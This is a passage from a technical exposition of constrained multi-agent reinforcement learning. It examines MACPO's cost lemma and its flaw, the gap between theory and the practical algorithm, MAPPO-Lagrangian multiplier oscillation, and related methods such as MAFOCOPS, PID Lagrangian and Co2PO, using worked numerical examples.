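$D^{\max}$ is the largest KL divergence over all states, and the maximum in $\nu^i$ is taken over all states and all of agent $i$'s actions.

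The last term accounts for the error from using states visited under the old policy. Gu and colleagues derive it from the bound behind single-agent trust region methods, in which the error grows with the square of the largest change in action probabilities. That square is at most the KL divergence. Because the agents of a product policy draw their actions independently, the team's divergence in any state is the sum of the individual divergences. Each agent's bound therefore depends on every other agent's step. Even if agent $i$ keeps its own policy, changes in its teammates' policies will lead the team to other states, where agent $i$ may incur different costs.

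How much movement does the lemma allow? With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\max|A_C^i|=1$,

$$\nu^i=\frac{4\times0.99\times1}{0.01^2}=39{,}600$$

Suppose agent $i$ is one unit below its cost limit and its own surrogate is zero. The team's divergences can then total at most $1/39{,}600$, or about 0.000025. If one agent uses this whole allowance on a choice between two equally likely actions, it can raise the probability of one action from 50% to about 50.4%. With the same allowance every round, it would need about 130 rounds to reach 90%.

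A maximum cost advantage of 1 is also a generous assumption. In a task that assigns a cost of 1 to every unsafe step, an agent that falls over and stays down incurs a discounted cost of up to 100. If the maximum advantage is 100, $\nu$ becomes almost 4 million and the allowance shrinks to a hundredth of its previous size.

### Leaving room for teammates

Each agent needs to respect its own limit and also avoid using up the room that its teammates need. Let $K$ be the sum of the divergences that the agents before agent $h$ have used in the current round. Agent $h$ may consider only policies whose predicted cost, including the error term, stays within its limit:

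$$e^h+L_C^h(\pi^h)+\nu^h\big(K+D^{\max}(\pi_k^h,\pi^h)\big)\le 0$$

Here $e^h$ is agent $h$'s excess under the old policy. Gu and colleagues' pseudocode multiplies the earlier agents' divergences by those agents' own values of $\nu$, but their proof requires agent $h$'s value, as written here. The difference matters when the agents' costs have different scales.

The condition protects agent $h$ from its own update and from the earlier ones. But what happens to agent 1 when agents 2 and 3 move after it? For this, the algorithm gives each agent a step radius $\delta^h$ based on everyone else's remaining room:

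$$D^{\max}(\pi_k^h,\pi^h)\le\delta^h=\min_{l\ne h}\Big(\frac{-e^l-L_C^l}{\nu^l}-K\Big)$$

$L_C^l$ is the surrogate cost of agent $l$'s update, or zero if agent $l$ has not updated yet. The fraction converts agent $l$'s remaining room into units of divergence, and subtracting $K$ removes what the team has already used. The teammate with the least room left limits the size of agent $h$'s update.

Suppose A and B each have one unit of room and $\nu=39{,}600$ for both. A moves first. Its new policy raises its own surrogate cost by 0.5 and has a divergence of 0.00001 from the old one, which adds another 0.396 to the bound. A has 0.104 units left, so B's radius is $0.104/39{,}600$, or about 0.0000026, roughly a tenth of what it would have been if B had moved first. A random order at least prevents the same agent from getting the larger step in every round.

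If one agent is exactly at its cost limit, every agent that moves before it in the round has a radius of zero. The agents after it can move only if it first lowers its own cost, and it gets no reward for helping them this way. The best feasible policy often lies exactly at a limit, as in the example of the fast and slow routes, so the updates can stall as the team approaches that policy.

### What the theorem promises

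Gu and colleagues' theorem states that, in this algorithm, the team's expected reward never falls from one round to the next and every agent's cost stays within its limit in every round. For the reward half, agent $h$ maximises its surrogate minus a penalty,

$$L^h(\pi^h)-\nu_R\,D^{\max}(\pi_k^h,\pi^h)$$

where $\nu_R$ has the same form as $\nu^i$ but uses the team's reward advantage. Keeping the old policy scores exactly zero, since the surrogate and the divergence both vanish. The best allowed policy must therefore score at least zero. By the advantage decomposition, the agents' scores add up to a lower bound on the team's gain, so the gain cannot be negative. It can be zero, however, and a team that has stalled satisfies the theorem perfectly.

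This argument holds only if the old policy is among the allowed ones, so every agent must start within its cost limits. If an agent starts above its limit, its old policy violates its own cost condition, its teammates' radii are negative, and there may be no allowed policy at all. According to a comment in the pseudocode, the algorithm can also start from unsafe policies. The comment refers to the experiments, in which the agents began with unsafe policies and soon came within their limits. Those results are evidence about the practical algorithm, which has a recovery step, but they don't extend the theorem to unsafe starts.

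### A gap in the lemma

The theorem's safety guarantee depends on the cost lemma, which, as stated, is false for some constrained Markov games that fit Gu and colleagues' definition.

Suppose car A is stuck in a queue, so its actions don't affect its costs. If car B runs a red light, A incurs a cost of 1 at the next step. B updates its policy, raising the probability that it runs the light from 0.1 to 0.2. With $\gamma=0.99$, A's expected cost rises from 0.099 to 0.198. A's cost surrogate is zero because A has not changed its policy. Its cost advantage is zero everywhere because its actions all have the same expected cost, so $\nu^A$ is also zero. The lemma's upper bound therefore stays at 0.099, half of A's true expected cost.

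When the single-agent bound is applied to a team, it requires the cost advantage of the joint action, because A's future costs depend on what every agent does now. Early in the proof, Gu and colleagues mistakenly use the cost advantage of A's own action, averaged over the other agents' old policies, which leaves out the direct effect of the others' new policies on A's future costs. Smaller steps don't solve the problem, because the missing effect shrinks in proportion to the change in the others' policies, while the KL term shrinks with the square of that change.

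The lemma holds if the other agents' current actions have no effect on agent $i$'s later costs. But that assumption excludes the example Gu and colleagues use to motivate their model, a car that runs a red light. In practice, the error may often go unnoticed, because $\nu$ is so large that the bound has room for effects it wasn't designed to cover. The reward half of the theorem is unaffected because the reward surrogates use the joint advantage throughout.

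The natural fix is to treat cost the same way as reward. Each agent would estimate how its update changes every teammate's cost, given the updates already made, and would accept only changes that keep all $n$ costs within their limits. This would be less convenient than the original lemma, under which an agent could predict its own cost from its own policy.

### The version that runs on neural networks

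Even with a correct lemma, nobody could run the algorithm exactly as written. A robot has far too many possible states for a program to find the one where a policy has changed the most. Gu and colleagues therefore replace the maximum divergence with the average over recorded states, drop the terms that contain $\nu$, and give every agent the same fixed radius $\delta$. Agent $h$ then solves

$$\max_{\pi^h}\;L^h(\pi^h)\quad\text{subject to}\quad e^h+L_C^h(\pi^h)\le0,\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi_k^h,\pi^h)\le\delta$$

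This is nearly CPO's problem. The reward surrogate takes account of the earlier agents' updates, but the cost condition doesn't.

The fixed radius is far larger than the theory allows. The paper's hyperparameter table lists 0.0065 for the simulated walking and running robots and 0.001 for the robot arms. With $\nu=39{,}600$, a single agent's step of 0.0065 would add 257 to the worst-case cost, while the cost limits in those tasks ranged from 0.2 to 5. Every agent gets its own radius of 0.0065, so the worst-case increase for the whole team is larger still. At these settings the bound provides no useful safety guarantee. If MACPO keeps its costs down in practice, it must be because the surrogate predictions are usually much better than the worst case and because the algorithm corrects itself when they are not.

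MACPO solves this problem for a neural network with the same linear and quadratic approximations as CPO. Let $x$ be the change in the agent's parameters. The agent then solves

$$\max_x\; g^{\top}x\quad\text{subject to}\quad e+b^{\top}x\le0,\qquad \tfrac12\,x^{\top}Hx\le\delta$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the reward surrogate, $b$ is the gradient of the cost surrogate, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average KL divergence. An agent with one cost limit has the solution

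$$x=\frac1\mu H^{-1}(g-\lambda b),\qquad \lambda=\max\Big(0,\frac{g^{\top}H^{-1}b+\mu e}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}\Big)$$

where $\mu$ is the multiplier of the trust region and $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier of the cost limit. The program finds both by solving the dual problem, which has one unknown per constraint, whereas the original problem has one per network parameter. The multiplier $\lambda$ is larger when the agent is further above its limit and when the direction that earns reward also raises cost. Unlike the multiplier in PPO-Lagrangian, it doesn't adjust slowly over many rounds. MACPO computes it afresh for each update.

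For example, suppose the agent has two parameters and the trust region is a circle of radius 1 (so $H$ is the identity and $\delta=0.5$). Let $g=(3,4)$ and $b=(1,0)$, so that only the first parameter affects cost. Without a cost limit, the best step is $(0.6,\,0.8)$, which increases reward by 5 and cost by 0.6. If the agent is 0.2 below its cost limit, the best step is $(0.2,\,0.98)$, which increases reward by about 4.5. If the agent is 0.5 above its limit, it has to decrease the first parameter. The best step is then $(-0.5,\,0.87)$, which still increases reward by about 2. If the agent is more than 1 above its limit, no step inside the circle can bring its cost within the limit.

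The program uses the conjugate gradient method, which finds an approximate update direction by repeatedly multiplying vectors by $H$. This avoids computing $H^{-1}$ directly, which would be impractical because $H$ has as many rows and columns as the network has parameters. As in CPO, a line search then shortens the step, here until the estimated reward improves and the estimated cost meets the limit.

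If this produces no feasible update, MACPO, like CPO, ignores reward and takes a recovery step:

$$x=-\alpha^j\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b$$

This step moves in the direction that lowers the predicted cost fastest, and it reaches the edge of the trust region when $j=0$. Because $\alpha$ is below 1, the line search can shorten the step by raising $j$. In the circle example, the full recovery step is $(-1,\,0)$, which lowers the cost by 1 and the reward by 3. Gu and colleagues argue that recovery is easy because each update is small, so an agent cannot have gone far over its limit. This is reasonable for an agent that has just overshot, but an agent that starts training with a high cost may need many recovery steps. The formula also handles only one cost. If an agent has broken two limits, lowering one cost may raise the other.

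### Where the guarantee breaks

Each simplification removes a particular part of the theorem's argument.

| In the theory | In the practical version | What no longer follows |
|---|---|---|
| Largest KL divergence over all states | Average over recorded states | The error bound for rare states |
| Radius based on teammates' remaining room | Same fixed radius for every agent | That later updates leave earlier agents within their limits |
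| Penalty $\nu_R$ on every change | Line search on recorded data | That the reward never falls |
| Exact surrogates and divergences | Linear and quadratic approximations | That an agent's own update respects its own limit |
| Exact costs and advantages | Estimates from a limited batch of data | Both halves of the theorem |
| Feasible start | Any start, with recovery steps | Safety early in training, and steady reward during recovery |

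The line search corrects some of the errors from the linear and quadratic approximations, because it checks the actual surrogate on the recorded data. It can't correct other problems. For example, averaging the divergence allows large changes in rare states. If the team spends one step in a thousand next to a cliff, an agent can change its behaviour there by a divergence of 6.5, which is close to a complete reversal, and still have an average of 0.0065. A batch of data may contain too few of these steps for the cost estimate to show the danger.

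The fixed radius is probably the most important change for a team. In the theoretical algorithm, the gap between an agent's cost and its limit restricts how far every later agent can move. In the practical version, each agent checks its own limit when its turn comes, and that limit isn't checked again until the next round of data. Each update therefore accounts for the earlier agents' updates when estimating reward, but not when estimating cost. A recovery step has the same weakness because it considers only the cost of the agent taking it.

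Zhao, Yang and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, blame the approximations for a more practical problem. They report that MACPO's updates often turn out infeasible, so that the algorithm has to take recovery steps, which undo progress and waste data. Their method, MAFOCOPS, solves the same problem for each agent without the matrix $H$. It first works out the best new policy as if the agent could choose its action probabilities freely in every state:

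$$\pi^*(a|s)\;\propto\;\pi_k^h(a|s)\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\mu}\big[\eta(s,a)-\lambda A_C^h(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

where $\eta(s,a)$ is the agent's reward advantage, averaged over the new policies of the agents before it. The algorithm then trains the network to imitate $\pi^*$ by ordinary gradient descent.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose a bold action and a timid one. The bold action has a reward advantage of $+1$ and a cost advantage of $+1$, and the timid one has $-1$ for both. With $\mu=2$ and $\lambda=0$, the formula raises the probability of the bold action from 50% to 73%. With $\lambda=1$, the reward and cost advantages cancel and the probability stays at 50%. With $\lambda=2$, it falls to 27%.

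MAFOCOPS therefore needs no recovery step, but its derivation again assumes that the current policy is feasible, and its bound on the worst-case cost relies on MACPO's lemma. In practice, Zhao and colleagues keep $\mu$ fixed and adjust $\lambda$ after each batch according to the measured excess cost. This makes the algorithm simpler, but the penalty changes only after the cost has occurred, as in PPO-Lagrangian and MAPPO-Lagrangian.

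Shek, Shi and Tokekar argue in *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation* that giving every agent the same fixed KL radius in HATRPO can also lead to slow updates and poor local optima. Their criticism concerns reward, but this choice looks questionable for safety too. Equal radii prevent an agent with little to learn from leaving its share of the divergence to one with a lot to learn, even though the cost lemma limits only the sum of the agents' divergences.

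### When the team shares one cost

In Gu and colleagues' own experiments, where several agents control one simulated robot, the costs don't quite have the per-agent form that the theory assumes. In the tasks with a four-legged robot, the cost is 1 when the robot's torso comes within 1.8 metres of a wall or the robot topples over. Whether either happens after a given step depends on what all the limbs do together.

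For a cost $C(s,\mathbf a)$ that depends on the joint action, an agent's own cost surrogate is no longer enough. The cost advantage of a joint action splits across the agents in the same way as the reward advantage, though, since the decomposition holds for any signal. Let $L_C^l$ now be the cost version of agent $l$'s reward surrogate, which averages over the new policies of the agents before it. Agent $h$ can then accept an update if

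$$J_C(\pi_k)+\sum_{l=1}^{h}\Big(L_C^l+\nu\,D^{\max}(\pi_k^l,\pi^l)\Big)\le d$$

To check this condition, agent $h$ needs the probability ratios of the agents before it, to reweight the recorded cost advantages, and the running total of the sum, which shows how much of the budget those agents have used. The earlier agents don't need a separate step radius to protect them, because every later agent checks the same team limit. An agent that keeps its old policy adds nothing to the sum, so if the team starts the round within its limit, every agent has at least one allowed choice.

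At the junction, two cars that each entered with probability 0.08 broke their limit of 0.01 by updating at the same time. If car A updates first instead, it raises its probability to 0.125, which brings the expected cost to exactly 0.01, and passes this on to car B. Car B then calculates that any increase in its own probability would break the limit, so it stays at 0.08 and the team remains within the limit.

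In 2023, Okawa and colleagues built a method on this principle called information-sharing constrained policy optimisation (IsCPO). According to Zheng and colleagues, IsCPO works with costs shared by the whole team, updates the agents in random order, and passes information about each agent's optimisation to the agents after it. Later agents can therefore account for how earlier updates affect the shared constraint. In MACPO, by contrast, agents pass on only information about reward within a round.

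Passing information along keeps the team within its budget but doesn't determine how the agents should share it. Zheng and colleagues point out that both MACPO and IsCPO coordinate the agents' updates without dividing the cost of a violation according to each agent's influence on it. At the junction, whichever car updates first takes all the available budget. A random order gives both cars the same chance of being first, but this only matters in the first round. Once A enters with probability 0.125 and the team is at its limit, B cannot raise its probability in any later round unless A lowers its own, even if B's trip is more urgent.

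## How MAPPO-Lagrangian turns cost limits into adjustable penalties

Alongside MACPO, Gu and colleagues propose a simpler method, MAPPO-Lagrangian. It keeps the sequential updates but replaces the hard cost condition with a penalty and limits the size of each step with the PPO clip. It needs no second derivatives, line search or recovery steps.

### From a limit to a penalty

Suppose we want to maximise a reward $f(x)$ under the condition $g(x)\le0$. Gu and colleagues start from the equivalent problem

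$$\max_x\,\min_{\lambda\ge0}\; f(x)-\lambda\,g(x)$$

A policy with reward 100 that is 2 over its limit scores $100-2\lambda$, which has no lower bound because $\lambda$ can be arbitrarily large. A policy with reward 60 that is 1 under its limit scores $60+\lambda$, which is at least 60 and equals 60 when $\lambda=0$. In the worst case, every infeasible policy scores minus infinity and every feasible policy scores its reward. The policy with the highest worst-case score is therefore the feasible policy with the highest reward.

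Applied to the problem that agent $h$ solves in the practical version of MACPO, this gives

$$\max_{\pi^h}\,\min_{\lambda^h\ge0}\; L^h(\pi^h)-\lambda^h\big(L_C^h(\pi^h)+e^h\big)$$

within the trust region.

MAPPO-Lagrangian alternates between small policy steps that raise this expression and small multiplier steps that lower it, because no program can raise $\lambda$ to infinity. Gu and colleagues also write the agent's problem with the minimum over $\lambda$ on the outside, so the policy responds to a given $\lambda$. Swapping the minimum and maximum can change the optimal value, and the difference is the duality gap that product policies may create.

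### One round of training

In its standard form, a round goes as follows:

1. The team runs its current policies and records states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. The program estimates the advantage $A_R$ of each recorded joint action and the cost advantage $A_C$ of each agent's own action. One critic predicts the team's reward, and a separate critic predicts each agent's cost.
3. The program draws a random order of agents. Each agent in turn forms the combined advantage $A_R-\lambda A_C$, using its own multiplier.
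4. The agent takes a few gradient steps on the PPO clip objective, with the combined advantage in place of the usual one. The program then reweights $A_R$ by the agent's probability ratios and hands it to the next agent, as in MACPO.
5. Each multiplier moves according to the measured excess: $\lambda\leftarrow[\lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)]_+$, where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ turns negative values into zero.
6. The critics train on the new data.

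MAPPO-Lagrangian keeps separate critics for reward and cost, so a change in the multiplier $\lambda$ doesn't by itself change what either critic should predict. Suppose a state has an expected future reward of 100 and an expected future cost of 40. The two critics can keep predicting 100 and 40 as $\lambda$ changes, and the program only has to combine them differently. A single critic for $R-\lambda C$ would have to change its prediction from 80 to 68 when $\lambda$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8. *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* puts the penalty into the reward itself, so its critic's target shifts whenever the multiplier does.

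The theorem on steady reward improvement and satisfied cost limits doesn't cover MAPPO-Lagrangian's training loop. Zheng and colleagues note that clipping and a finite number of noisy multiplier updates don't force the policies to meet the cost limits at each iteration.

### A constant that should not matter

In the paper's derivation, the combined advantage has an extra term:

$$A_R-\lambda\,(A_C+e)$$

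The excess $e$ is the same for every action, so it subtracts the constant $\lambda e$ from all of them. Before clipping, this has no effect on the expected gradient. With PPO's probability ratio $r$, any constant $c$ gives

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_{old}}[r\,c]=c\sum_a\pi_{old}(a|s)\,\frac{\pi_{new}(a|s)}{\pi_{old}(a|s)}=c\sum_a\pi_{new}(a|s)=c$$

The result is $c$ for any new policy, so its gradient is zero. Lowering the value of every action equally doesn't favor one over another. In a finite sample, the ratios don't average exactly 1, so the constant adds some noise.

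The constant no longer cancels under clipping, because the clip treats positive and negative advantages differently. Suppose an agent takes a rare action with probability 0.1 and a common one with probability 0.9, and their combined advantages are $+9$ and $-1$. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the rare action's term in the objective stops growing once its probability reaches 0.12. But the common action has a negative advantage, so the objective keeps improving until that action's probability falls to 0.72, which leaves 0.28 for the rare action. Now suppose $\lambda=0.5$ and the agent's cost is 4 below its limit. The constant adds 2 to both advantages, making them $+11$ and $+1$. Raising the rare action's probability above 0.12 now lowers the objective, so the policy stops at 0.12 instead of 0.28.

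Gu and colleagues' pseudocode omits the constant. Subtracting the average from the combined advantages, a common step in PPO implementations, would also remove it.

### Lag, overshoot and oscillation

Suppose an action has $A_R=2$ and $A_C=1.5$. At $\lambda=0.5$, its combined advantage is $2-0.75=1.25$, so the update makes the action more likely. If the agent's measured cost is 40 against a limit of 25, then with $\eta=0.02$ the multiplier rises to $0.5+0.02\times15=0.8$. The combined advantage falls to 0.8 but is still positive, so the update still makes the action more likely, even though the action adds to the cost and the agent is 60% over its limit. The combined advantage turns negative, making the action less likely, only when $\lambda$ exceeds $4/3$. At $\lambda=2$, for example, it is $-1$.

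The delay also works in the other direction. Suppose that the agent's cost rises by 5 per round while the update encourages the action and falls by 5 while the update discourages it. Starting from the same numbers, the standard rule gives:

| Round | Measured cost | λ after the update | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 50 | 1.7 | −0.55 |
| 8 | 25 | 2.7 | −2.05 |
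| 13 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 18 | 25 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| 21 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The multiplier $\lambda$ peaks when the cost returns to the limit, because it accumulates the excess cost until then. At its peak of 2.7, it is twice as high as necessary, so the cost keeps falling to zero. By the time the cost is back at 25, $\lambda$ has dropped to 0.2 and the next violation is under way. In round 21, the cost and $\lambda$ are back at their round 1 values.

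The average cost over this cycle is exactly 25, so a report that averaged over training would show the policy meeting its limit, even though it exceeds the limit in 9 out of 20 rounds. Real policies usually change more gradually near the balance point, which dampens the swings, but the mechanism is the same. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that this kind of training can oscillate.

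The two settings that matter most are the starting value of $\lambda$ and its learning rate. *Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation of the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, says that the agent may earn little reward if either is large and may break the cost limit if neither is. Users have to look for a compromise by hand.

### Several multipliers moving at once

In a team, each agent's cost also depends on the other agents' policies, which their own multipliers are changing. Suppose two cars, A and B, each enter a junction with probability 0.2, and each incurs a cost of 1 if they collide. Each has an expected cost of 0.04 and a limit of 0.01. If B doesn't change, A has to reduce its probability to 0.05 to meet the limit. B's multiplier likewise pushes B towards 0.05. Since each penalty corrects the whole excess, the two together overcorrect, and the expected cost drops to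 0.0025, a quarter of the limit. Both multipliers then fall, and both cars enter more often at the same time.

An agent's cost can also fall because of another agent's behavior. If A's cost drops because B has become more careful, A's multiplier drops too, and A becomes less careful. When B later becomes less careful, A exceeds its limit again, and its penalty is now too low. Sequential updates don't prevent this, since the multipliers are updated using costs from the previous round of data.

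Differences in scale add to the problem when all agents use the same $\eta$. With $\eta=0.02$, an agent with a cost of 40 and a limit of 25 has its multiplier raised by 0.3. An agent with a cost of 0.4 and a limit of 0.2 is further over its limit in relative terms, but its multiplier rises by only 0.004. Zheng and colleagues divide the excess by the limit before multiplying by $\eta$, which gives 0.6 for the first agent and 1.0 for the second.

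Das, Paternain and Chamon (2025), in *The Lagrangian Method For Solving Constrained Markov Games*, deal more directly with teammates whose policies keep changing. Their agents solve the whole game defined by the current multipliers before the multipliers are updated, so the multipliers can respond to settled policies rather than ones still changing. However, solving a game takes far more computation than a few clipped steps. Their agents also have individual rewards, so the setting is broader than a cooperative team.

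### A multiplier that restarts at zero

Gu and colleagues' pseudocode differs from the standard loop in a way that changes what the multiplier is. At the start of every agent's turn it sets $\lambda$ to 0. The agent then passes over the data several times (five in the experiments), and after each pass the multiplier takes a step:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\Big[\lambda+\alpha_\lambda\Big((1-\gamma)\,e+\sum_t r_t\,A_C(s_t,a_t)\Big)\Big]_+$$

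where the program averages the sum over episodes. Zheng and colleagues say that their MAPPO-Lagrangian baseline follows this pseudocode and resets the multipliers at each actor's optimisation phase.

With a reset, the agent finds a new multiplier for each update instead of learning one over many rounds. MACPO does this too, but it solves for the right value, while MAPPO-Lagrangian takes a few steps towards it. Resetting fits the derivation, which starts from the problem of one agent in one round. Gu and colleagues appear to have a single-update multiplier in mind when they write that five steps can be too few to solve the constrained problem exactly early in training, and that more steps would help.

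With the paper's settings of $\alpha_\lambda=0.001$ and $\gamma=0.99$, an agent that is 15 over its limit has an excess that adds $0.001\times0.01\times15=0.00015$ to $\lambda$ per step, or 0.00075 over five steps. The action in the earlier example needs a multiplier of $4/3$ before training discourages it, which would take almost 9,000 steps at this rate. The sum of reweighted cost advantages can add more, but it begins near zero because advantages average to zero under the old policy, and it grows only if the update shifts the policy towards costly actions. Restarting the multiplier at zero therefore lets it counter new increases in cost but does little to reduce an existing excess.

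The pseudocode also computes the combined advantage only once, after setting $\lambda$ to zero and before the five passes. Taken literally, this means the penalty never affects the policy. The program has to recompute the combined advantage after each step for the multiplier to have any effect. In Zheng and colleagues' traffic task, MAPPO-Lagrangian cut the time above the limit to under 1% of MAPPO's, so their version evidently does something similar.

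The pseudocode also estimates the agent's expected cost by averaging the cost critic's predictions over all recorded states, but the limit applies to the cost expected from the start of an episode. If an agent always incurs a cost of 1 in its first step and none afterwards, its true expected cost is 1, but the average prediction over 1,000 steps is about 0.001.

The paper's table of settings also lists a "Lagrangian coef" of 0.78, which the paper doesn't define. If this is the multiplier's starting value, the action in the example begins with a combined advantage of $2-0.78\times1.5=0.83$. If $\lambda$ resets to 0.78 every round, the penalty weight is nearly fixed, which is the approach that constrained methods were meant to replace. If $\lambda$ carries over between rounds, the weight is learned, but slowly. An excess of 15 adds 0.00075 per round, so the multiplier needs about 740 rounds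 to get from 0.78 to $4/3$, or nearly 12 million steps of experience with the paper's batches of 16,000 steps.

By contrast, OmniSafe uses an optimiser to adjust the multiplier according to the difference between the mean episode cost and the limit, so the multiplier is learned in the usual sense. Two programs called Lagrangian methods can therefore differ in whether their multipliers carry over the effect of past violations. SafeDiSTL's multiplier carries over from round to round, so when Zheng and colleagues compare SafeDiSTL with their baseline, they are comparing two kinds of multiplier as well as two ways of dividing the cost.

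Gu and colleagues' version of MAPPO-Lagrangian learned to respect the cost limits in most of their tests. They describe MACPO's constraints as hard and MAPPO-Lagrangian's as soft. MACPO's cost fell steadily, while MAPPO-Lagrangian was less exact early on and then stabilised. However, in one demonstration video in their code repository, set in a corridor with folded walls, they label MAPPO-Lagrangian's behaviour unsafe and MACPO's safe.

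### Damping the multiplier

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat the multiplier as a control problem, like a thermostat. The standard update is what engineers call integral control, because $\lambda$ is a running total of past excesses. Stooke and colleagues add a proportional term, which depends on the current excess, and a derivative term, which depends on how fast the cost is changing. In a simple form,

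$$\lambda_k=\Big[K_I\sum_{j\le k}e_j+K_P\,e_k+K_D\,(e_k-e_{k-1})\Big]_+$$

Suppose the oscillating example gains a proportional term with $K_P=0.05$, while $K_I$ stays at 0.02 and the starting value at 0.5. The first update then gives $\lambda=0.8+0.75=1.55$, which is enough to discourage the action at once. The cost returns to 25 after three rounds and then stays between 20 and 30, instead of swinging between 0 and 50. The proportional term works because it disappears as soon as the cost is back at the limit, whereas the running total doesn't. The derivative term can raise the penalty when the cost is climbing but still below the limit.

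Stooke and colleagues report better results and less sensitivity to settings on Safety Gym, where each task has one learning agent. In a team, the derivative term would also react when a change in a teammate's behavior affects the agent's cost. This could help the agent respond early, or it could spread one agent's swings to the others.

Because the multiplier $\lambda$ is a running total, it can also grow too large when the starting policy is very unsafe. Suppose the cost is 200 for the first 20 rounds, against a limit of 25. With $\eta=0.02$, $\lambda$ climbs by 3.5 per round and reaches 70. Even if the agent's cost then drops to zero, $\lambda$ falls by only 0.5 per round, so it takes almost 140 rounds to get back to $4/3$, and until then the agent has little incentive to do anything useful.

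*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the total with a weighted average of past excesses, which can't grow beyond the largest of them. This prevents the build-up, but if the cost settles exactly at the limit, the average decays to zero, and so does the penalty, whereas the total would keep its value. To hold $\lambda$ at $4/3$ when $K_P+K_I=0.2$, the agent's cost must stay about 6.7 above the limit permanently.

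*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes adjusting the multiplier with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). The controller estimates the combined effect of all disturbances pushing the cost away from its target, without modeling each one, and adjusts the multiplier to cancel it. The paper shows that the standard and PID updates have the form of special cases of the ADRC update, and reports less oscillation. The method seems well suited to teams, where changes in the other agents' policies are such a disturbance, but all the experiments so far are in simulation.

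A cap on $\lambda$ is a cruder safeguard. It prevents the build-up, but it also limits how strong the penalty can become. Zheng and colleagues cap $\lambda$ at 2 for some of their individual constraints. At that cap, an action with $A_R=2$ and $A_C=0.5$ has a combined advantage of $2 - 2 \times 0.5 = 1$, so training would keep encouraging it no matter how far the agent was over its cost limit.

The choice of optimiser for the multiplier can decide whether agents mostly avoid violations or mostly complete the task. Zheng and colleagues tested two versions of their method that both give every agent an equal share of the cost and differ only in how the multiplier is updated. One used a fixed learning rate, and the other used Adam, a common optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. In the navigation task with a per-step cost, 90% of episodes with the fixed rate were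 free of violations, but only 13% reached the goal. With Adam, 12% were free of violations and 61% reached the goal. The share of episodes that did both was similar, at 12% with the fixed rate and 10% with Adam. In the traffic task with the same kind of cost, agents trained with the fixed rate spent almost no time above the limit but completed only 39% as many trips as unconstrained MAPPO. With Adam, they completed 88% as many trips as MAPPO but spent 98.5% as much time above the limit.

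A likely reason is that Adam changes the multiplier by roughly the same amount whether the excess is small or large, so the multiplier responds too slowly to large violations. Whatever the reason, changing a single line of code moved the method from nearly always safe to nearly always unsafe. If a comparison of two constrained algorithms doesn't tune this line for both, its results may mostly reflect that line rather than other differences between the algorithms.

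### MAFOCOPS: solve first, then imitate

MAFOCOPS keeps the learned price but replaces the clip. As described earlier, it first works out an ideal policy $\pi^*$ without regard to what the network can represent. Usually no setting of the network's parameters reproduces $\pi^*$ exactly, so Zhao and colleagues project it back by minimising the KL divergence between the network's policy $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi^*$. In each state, with $\mu$ as in the earlier formula for $\pi^*$, the gradient of this divergence is

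$$\nabla D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_k)-\frac1\mu\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_k}\Big[\frac{\nabla\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_k(a|s)}\,\big(A_R-\lambda A_C\big)\Big]$$

The first term keeps the policy close to the old one, as clipping does in PPO. The second term contains the same combined advantage as MAPPO-Lagrangian. The two algorithms are therefore more similar than their derivations suggest.

Zhao and colleagues add two safeguards. The program ignores any state in which the new policy has already moved further than $\delta$ from the old one, and it stops the update once the average divergence exceeds $\delta$. These safeguards can take effect well before the policy reaches $\pi^*$. In the earlier example with a bold and a timid action, $\pi^*$ raised the bold action's probability from 50% to 73%. With $\delta=0.01$, the program would start ignoring that state when the probability reached about 57%, though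 it could still reach 73% over several rounds.

The update rule for the multiplier $\lambda$ comes from a similar approximation. The exact gradient for $\lambda$ involves the current excess cost plus the change in cost that $\pi^*$ would bring. Zhao and colleagues reason that the new policy stays close to the old one, so they set the predicted change to zero. This gives the standard update, with $\lambda$ kept between 0 and a maximum. They update $\lambda$ before the agent's policy, so each policy step uses a penalty based on the latest data, but the lag and the overshoot remain.

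### Co2PO: warnings before the violation

In *Co2PO*, Patel and Truong (2026) try to prevent violations before the multiplier has to respond to them. They argue that many accidents in a team come from poor timing or from agents being unaware of each other, and that a penalty applied afterwards does little to fix either problem.

Each agent has a predictor that uses the agent's own observations to estimate whether its cost will exceed a limit at any point in the next eight steps. During training, the program checks the prediction against what happened. If the predicted risk is above a threshold, the agent posts a message on a blackboard that its teammates can read. The message contains a summary of the agent's state, a learned vector for its intention, a signal for giving way and the predicted risk. Each agent reads up to three messages from the senders whose states are most similar to its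 own, and picks an action based on those messages and its observations. The risk threshold adjusts automatically so that agents post about 5% of the time.

The rest of Co2PO is a Lagrangian method with the usual combined advantage, clipping, and one multiplier for the team's cost. Unlike MAPPO-Lagrangian, it needs a working communication channel after training.

Patel and Truong compared the methods on seven simulated tasks, with three random seeds each and a cost limit of 25. In the four tasks where robots must run without exceeding a safe speed, the best policy within the limit earned an average reward of 1,709 with Co2PO and 1,593 with MAPPO-Lagrangian. Final costs averaged 12.3 for Co2PO and 1.5 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Under the standard update, a cost as far below the limit as MAPPO-Lagrangian's should drive the multiplier to zero and let the robots run faster. Its penalty may have stayed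 too high for too long.

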